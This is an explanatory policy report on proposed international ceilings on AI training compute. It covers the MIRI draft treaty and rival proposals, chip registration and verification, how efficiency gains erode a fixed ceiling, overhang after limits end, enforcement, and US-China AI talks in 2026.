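If the United States and China obeyed the same limit, there would be much less reason to fear that China would overtake American companies that slowed down. Since 2023, researchers have proposed several worldwide ceilings on the FLOP used in any single training run. No government has adopted one. Even a perfectly enforced ceiling would become less effective every year as training methods improved, so the most detailed proposal would also restrict AI research and put nearly all AI chips under inspection.

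*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is a draft treaty by four researchers at MIRI. They define superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity, and they want to prevent it until people know how to build it safely, which might take decades. They estimate that a pause by the US alone would gain about six months before a Chinese company caught up, and that if the US and China both paused but nobody enforced the pause elsewhere, another developer would probably catch up in a couple of years.

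### What the draft would ban

| Training run | Rule | Approximate cost at $2 per GPU-hour |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | No approval needed | Up to $19,000 |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | American and Chinese inspectors must approve it | $19,000 to $1.9 million |
| Over 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned | Over $1.9 million |
| Over 10²³ FLOP of further training on an existing model | Banned | Over $190,000 |

The ceiling is less than a hundredth of the size of the largest runs so far. DeepSeek's V3, at roughly 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, would have exceeded it. Scher and colleagues set it low because nobody can predict before training a model what it will be able to do, and they wanted a margin for error.

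People could keep using existing models, including the 50 to 100 that developers had trained above the ceiling by mid-2025. The lower cap on further training is meant to stop companies from greatly improving those models. Self-driving cars, medical technology and safety tests could get exemptions, even for runs above the ceiling.

To train a model between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, a company would submit its code, its data and an estimate of the FLOP. Inspectors from the US and China would then have to approve the run in writing at the data center, and the company could use only methods on an approved list. A new technical agency could pause the run if the model showed worrying abilities. An executive council, initially just those two countries, would oversee the agency, and either country could veto its decisions.

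### Finding the chips

A ceiling on FLOP cannot be enforced if people can train models on chips that nobody knows about. The draft would therefore require every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s to be in a monitored facility. Such a cluster cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few individuals own one. Countries would have 120 days to register their clusters and would update the register at least every 90 days. Owners could keep their chips and use them remotely, but would need approval to move them.

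The table shows why large clusters are the priority. Its times assume that chips use 8-bit numbers and run at half their peak speed, which is about 3.3 times as fast as the rate used to calculate the costs above.

| Cluster size in H100-equivalents | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP | When Scher and colleagues expect countries to have registered such clusters |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 3 hours | Day 1 |
| 10,000 | 28 hours | Day 1 |
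| 1,000 | 12 days | Day 10 |
| 100 | 117 days | Day 100 |
| 16 | 2 years | Year 2 |

Satellites can spot the largest data centers by their size, heat and power lines. Finding small clusters takes sales records, interviews, informants and police work. By the draft's own estimates, countries would miss the 120-day deadline for the smallest clusters, although those clusters would need years to reach the ceiling.

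Large numbers of hidden chips would be much more dangerous. Scher and colleagues think smugglers have probably taken between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China. If 10,000 of these stayed hidden, they could complete a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP in about four months.

New chips are easier to track because so few companies make them. TSMC, in Taiwan, makes around 90% of the most advanced processors, and ASML, in the Netherlands, makes all the machines that print their finest circuits. Inspectors would follow each AI chip from the factory to a registered data center. Members generally couldn't sell AI chips to countries outside the agreement, which would give those countries a reason to join.

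### Checking what the chips do

Inspectors would also have to confirm that registered chips weren't being used for banned training. They could measure power use and network traffic, install cameras, or rerun some of the jobs a company declared. The draft also allows limits on chip speed, like the on-chip controls designed at Princeton.

A promising method is to slow the connections between groups of chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* gives an example in which 128 chips have fast links to one another but a very slow link to the outside. The slow link can carry text to customers, but not the much larger amounts of data that groups would need to exchange to train a model together. Companies could do this with minor changes to existing equipment, whereas most of the other methods in that report need years of research. Until better methods are ready, inspectors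 would have to be on site. If they couldn't tell what some chips were doing, the owner would have to switch those chips off.

The draft allows inspections of undeclared sites at 24 hours' notice, up to 20 a year in each country. But the executive council would have to approve each one by consensus, so the US or China could veto an inspection of its own territory. The other country would then have to rely on its spies, satellites and informants. The draft encourages informants by promising them and their families asylum.

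### Other proposed ceilings

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) proposed the same ceiling two years earlier, with regulation starting at 10²¹ FLOP. Its treaty would also ban possessing and using models above the ceiling, so companies would have had to withdraw GPT-4. The treaty has much less detail on enforcement. Countries would report their own large concentrations of chips and later negotiate the creation of an inspection agency. The agency could lift the ceiling once it had compelling evidence that it could build human-level AI and superintelligence safely. A companion paper, *Taking control* (Miotti, 2023), proposes that an internationally governed institution do the safety research.

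A growth limit would let training runs keep getting larger, but more slowly. In 2023, Jaime Sevilla of Epoch AI suggested 0.2 orders of magnitude a year, which is 10^0.2, or about 1.6-fold. A proposal based on that figure would have applied it until 2050:

largest run allowed in year Y = 10^(24 + 0.2 × (Y − 2022)) FLOP

The proposed ceiling would allow training runs of up to 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP in 2026. A run the size of GPT-4's, which probably took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, would not have been allowed until 2029. Supporters wanted a simple shared goal, like the 2°C target for global warming, that governments could agree on before working out how to meet it. Critics replied that companies without a model like GPT-4 would never accept six years of disadvantage, and that the limit should start from the largest existing run.

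If methods improve threefold a year, the growth limit would cut the growth of effective compute from 15-fold a year to about 4.8-fold. That removes about 40% of the growth on a logarithmic scale, compared with 60% for a fixed ceiling.

*How to not build AGI*, a chapter by Anthony Aguirre in *Keep the Future Human*, proposes a much higher ceiling of 10²⁷ FLOP. It also proposes a speed limit of 10²⁰ FLOP per second on running an AI system, roughly the peak speed of 100,000 H100s. The speed limit addresses the capability a system can gain by doing more computation after training, which the other proposals leave out.

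| Proposal | Largest run allowed | Models already above the limit | How the limit changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10²⁴ FLOP | Still allowed | Can fall as methods improve |
| Miotti | 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned | Review at least once a year |
| Growth limit | 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP in 2026 | Not addressed | Rises 1.6-fold a year |
| Keep the Future Human | 10²⁷ FLOP | Banned | Adjustable |

### How better methods weaken a fixed ceiling

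If methods become r times as efficient each year, then after t years a run at the ceiling does what a run r^t times larger does now. At a threefold gain,

3⁵ = 243

so after five years a run of 10²⁴ FLOP would do what 2.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP does today. To keep capability at the original level, the ceiling would have to fall to 10²⁴ ÷ 243, or about 4 × 10²¹ FLOP. A run of that size would cost less than $8,000 at today's prices.

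The limit on unregistered clusters would have to fall at the same rate. Over four years it would drop from 16 H100s to a fifth of one, about the speed of a single high-end gaming card, and inspectors can't visit everyone who owns such a card.

The true rate of improvement may be much faster. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, cites estimates from threefold to 60-fold a year.

| Yearly gain in efficiency | Ceiling needed after one year | Time until 10²⁴ FLOP does what 10²⁶ does now | Time until the cluster limit falls to one gaming card |
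|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 3.3 × 10²³ FLOP | 4.2 years | 4 years |
| 10-fold | 10²³ FLOP | 2 years | 23 months |
| 60-fold | 1.7 × 10²² FLOP | 13 months | 13 months |

Scher and colleagues chose their ceiling with the methods of mid-2025 in mind, so more than a year of this erosion has already happened.

A ceiling might lose its effect more slowly than the table implies, because the most valuable methods seem to help mainly in large runs, which the treaty would ban. Developers would also have no new large models to copy, though they would still have the old ones.

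### When would control become infeasible?

Barnett thinks limits on compute would probably stop working if one consumer chip were enough to train a catastrophically dangerous model, whether that model could cause a catastrophe itself or help build a dangerous successor. Nobody knows how much compute training such a model would take, so the gaming-card column above shows when inspections would become impractical, not when a card could train a dangerous model.

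Governments could lose control much earlier if someone trained a dangerous model in a large data center. A model that takes 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train can run on a few. The weights of the largest open models take up about a terabyte, which fits on an ordinary hard drive, and nobody can prove that a company has deleted every copy. Once the model exists, inspectors would have to monitor everyone capable of running it, so Barnett argues that governments need to act before anyone trains it.

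Developers might also learn to train large models across many small clusters. A hundred unregistered clusters of 16 H100s each could reach 10²⁴ FLOP in about a week if they worked together as efficiently as chips in one building. The draft treaty bans this, but the clusters might be hard to find. Governments could limit the memory of unregistered clusters, lower the 16-chip limit, or ask internet providers to look for suspicious traffic.

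Barnett finds no clear point of no return in any of these trends and concludes that governments should prepare early. They could start tracking chips, keep chip production in a few places, and encourage small users to rent chips instead of buying them. These steps would cost far less than a pause and would also help enforce milder limits. But steering small users toward rented chips would give the big cloud companies even more control over who can use AI.

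### Restricting research

Lowering the ceiling every year works only while inspectors can still find the computers that matter. Scher and colleagues' draft therefore also restricts research that would make general-purpose AI more capable or cheaper to train, help people train models across scattered clusters, or produce more efficient AI chips. Research on specific uses, such as medical diagnosis or robots for a particular task, could continue.

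Without these restrictions, most inventors could keep working under the ceiling. Of the 36 innovations in Barnett's earlier catalog, 24 needed less than 10²² FLOP in total, so researchers could have tested them without telling anyone.

Scher and colleagues think inspectors could monitor AI researchers, because the leading companies employ only about 5,000 of them and perhaps a few hundred are critical. Governments would interview researchers, track where they work and place auditors in high-risk organizations. But about 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences, and millions have some technical knowledge of AI. A small group with a clever idea and ordinary computers would be much harder to detect than a large company.

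AI itself might also do the research. The draft lets people run existing models because, as of August 2025, those models didn't seem capable enough to speed up AI research much. METR's findings at Anthropic in 2026 make that assumption doubtful. If current models can invent better methods, a treaty would have to monitor how people use them as well as how they train new ones. That would be more intrusive, and Scher and colleagues don't know how difficult it would be.

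The restrictions would also stop research that most scientists consider legitimate. Scher and colleagues concede that banning research is "normally a bad idea" but see no other way to make a long pause last. Someone who wanted a pause of only a year or two might reasonably accept some erosion of the ceiling and leave research alone. With a threefold gain in efficiency each year, the ceiling would weaken by a factor of nine in two years, but with a 60-fold gain it would weaken by a factor of 3,600.

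### When progress catches up after a limit ends

Companies could quickly train much larger models once a ceiling ends. According to AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang*, this happens only if developers can make up the progress they lost and either the limit ends suddenly or someone evades it.

Suppose a ceiling holds training runs at their present size for three years, while the compute that companies could afford to use grows fivefold a year. When it ends, they can train models with 5³, or 125, times as much compute. How much time the ceiling gained depends on how much of the lost progress they recover:

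lasting delay = length of the limit × (1 − share of lost progress recovered)

If developers make up all the lost progress, the lasting delay is zero, and society has to deal with three years of progress at once. If they make up half, the delay is 18 months. If they continue at their old speed from where they stopped, the delay is the full three years.

Companies could easily catch up after the limit ended if they had kept buying chips to serve customers and had already worked out how to use them for training. Catching up would be harder if they needed practice with runs of intermediate size, since a run of 10²⁸ FLOP will probably go better for a team that did one of 10²⁷ a year earlier. Less capable models would also have earned less money, attracted less investment and given researchers less help, so companies might have fewer chips and weaker methods than they would have had without the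 limit. AI Impacts expects a partial recovery and doubts that history offers a close comparison.

A ceiling could end suddenly because its law expired, a court struck it down, or a government panicked about a rival's progress. Raising the ceiling gradually would prevent a jump in the size of training runs. If the government in the example raised it tenfold a year while affordable compute kept growing fivefold, companies would take about seven years to close the 125-fold gap. The growth limit from 2023 raises the ceiling gradually from the start, so the gap after three years would be about 31-fold instead of 125-fold.

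Unused chips would do no harm if a ceiling were permanent and nobody could evade it. The MIRI draft has no expiry date, but it is meant to end once people can build superintelligence safely, and any country may leave with 12 months' notice.

### Would fewer chips help?

Breakout time is the time between a country's decision to break the agreement and its success in building superintelligence. With today's chips, it could be short. Running at 30% of their peak speed, the chips OpenAI had at the end of 2025 could complete a 10²⁷ FLOP training run in about 22 days. Inspectors would probably notice, but other countries would have only weeks to respond.

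Scher and colleagues estimate that if governments dismantled existing chips and chip factories, a country might need a decade or more to rebuild them. They decided against dismantling because people would lose current AI and because they believe inspections can work. Their draft instead lets the executive council limit the number of new chips each year. The limit would allow countries to replace old chips and add a few more, so it would prevent a large buildup but wouldn't reduce the number of countries that could break out quickly. AI chips typically last only a few years, so a limit below the replacement rate would reduce the stock without destroying any chips.

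A country that wanted to leave the agreement would first have to hand over or disable its large clusters and chipmaking equipment. This is probably the least believable rule in the draft, because a country that wanted to race would have little reason to obey it. North Korea left the nuclear nonproliferation treaty and built weapons despite sanctions. Scher and colleagues mention a stronger option, in which the US and China each install switches that can permanently shut down the other's clusters. Each country would then have to trust the other never to use the switches in an unrelated dispute.

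### Enforcement, power and lost benefits

Sanctions would normally come first if a country broke the rules. As a last resort, the draft lets members sabotage or seize another country's AI chips, or destroy them in a military attack, even if that country never signed. Only members would have promised not to retaliate.

The threat might deter a small country. It is much less believable against the US or China, which both have nuclear weapons. Between those two, the agreement would depend on each believing that superintelligence threatened its own survival. If one thought it could control the technology, it would have a strong reason to cheat.

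Critics also worry that the treaty would concentrate power. Two governments would control the council, decide which research to allow and keep track of researchers. Scher and colleagues reply that a race is more dangerous because it could leave one to ten people in control of a superintelligence. That reply works only if somebody could control it, which they consider unlikely with current methods. Their stronger argument is that governments already inspect nuclear plants and restrict nuclear research, and that a treaty could limit how officials use their new powers.

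The third drawback is losing the good that better AI would have done. General-purpose models would stop improving, perhaps for decades. Narrow systems could still improve, and inspectors would have approved one as small as AlphaFold 2, which needed fewer than 10²³ FLOP. Scher and colleagues accept the lost benefits, along with losses for investors and the end of America's technological lead, because they consider even a 10% chance of human extinction unacceptable. A decades-long ban gives up too much for someone who puts that chance far lower, or who expects a few years of safety research to be enough. A temporary ceiling would give up less, but it would leave more of the overhang problem to solve.

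### What the US and China have agreed

The US and China have not agreed to limit training runs, chips or research. Roytburg (2026) reported in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* that the two countries held their first AI dialogue in September, while President Trump was publicly rejecting guardrails.

They then agreed to keep talking and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. The American statement, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), calls the talks a "Super Intelligence" dialogue, using Trump's preferred name for AI, while the Chinese statement calls them an AI dialogue. Neither mentions a limit on superintelligence in the sense used by Scher and colleagues. The countries also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026).

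Trump and President Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. They agreed to establish "minimum guardrails" for AI, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), though the US had tightened its chip export rules just beforehand. The same day, Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reported that the two leaders remained far apart on international rules.

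Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that Trump and Xi both wanted humans always to be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Neither government has explained how this would work, according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026).

Scher and colleagues outline one hypothetical way that small steps like these could lead to a treaty. The two countries start with joint declarations and a secure channel between officials. They then tell each other about large training runs in advance and exchange confidential lists of their data centers. They negotiate a ceiling only after taking these steps. The incident channel fits the early part of this scenario, but neither country has publicly promised to give advance notice of its training runs.
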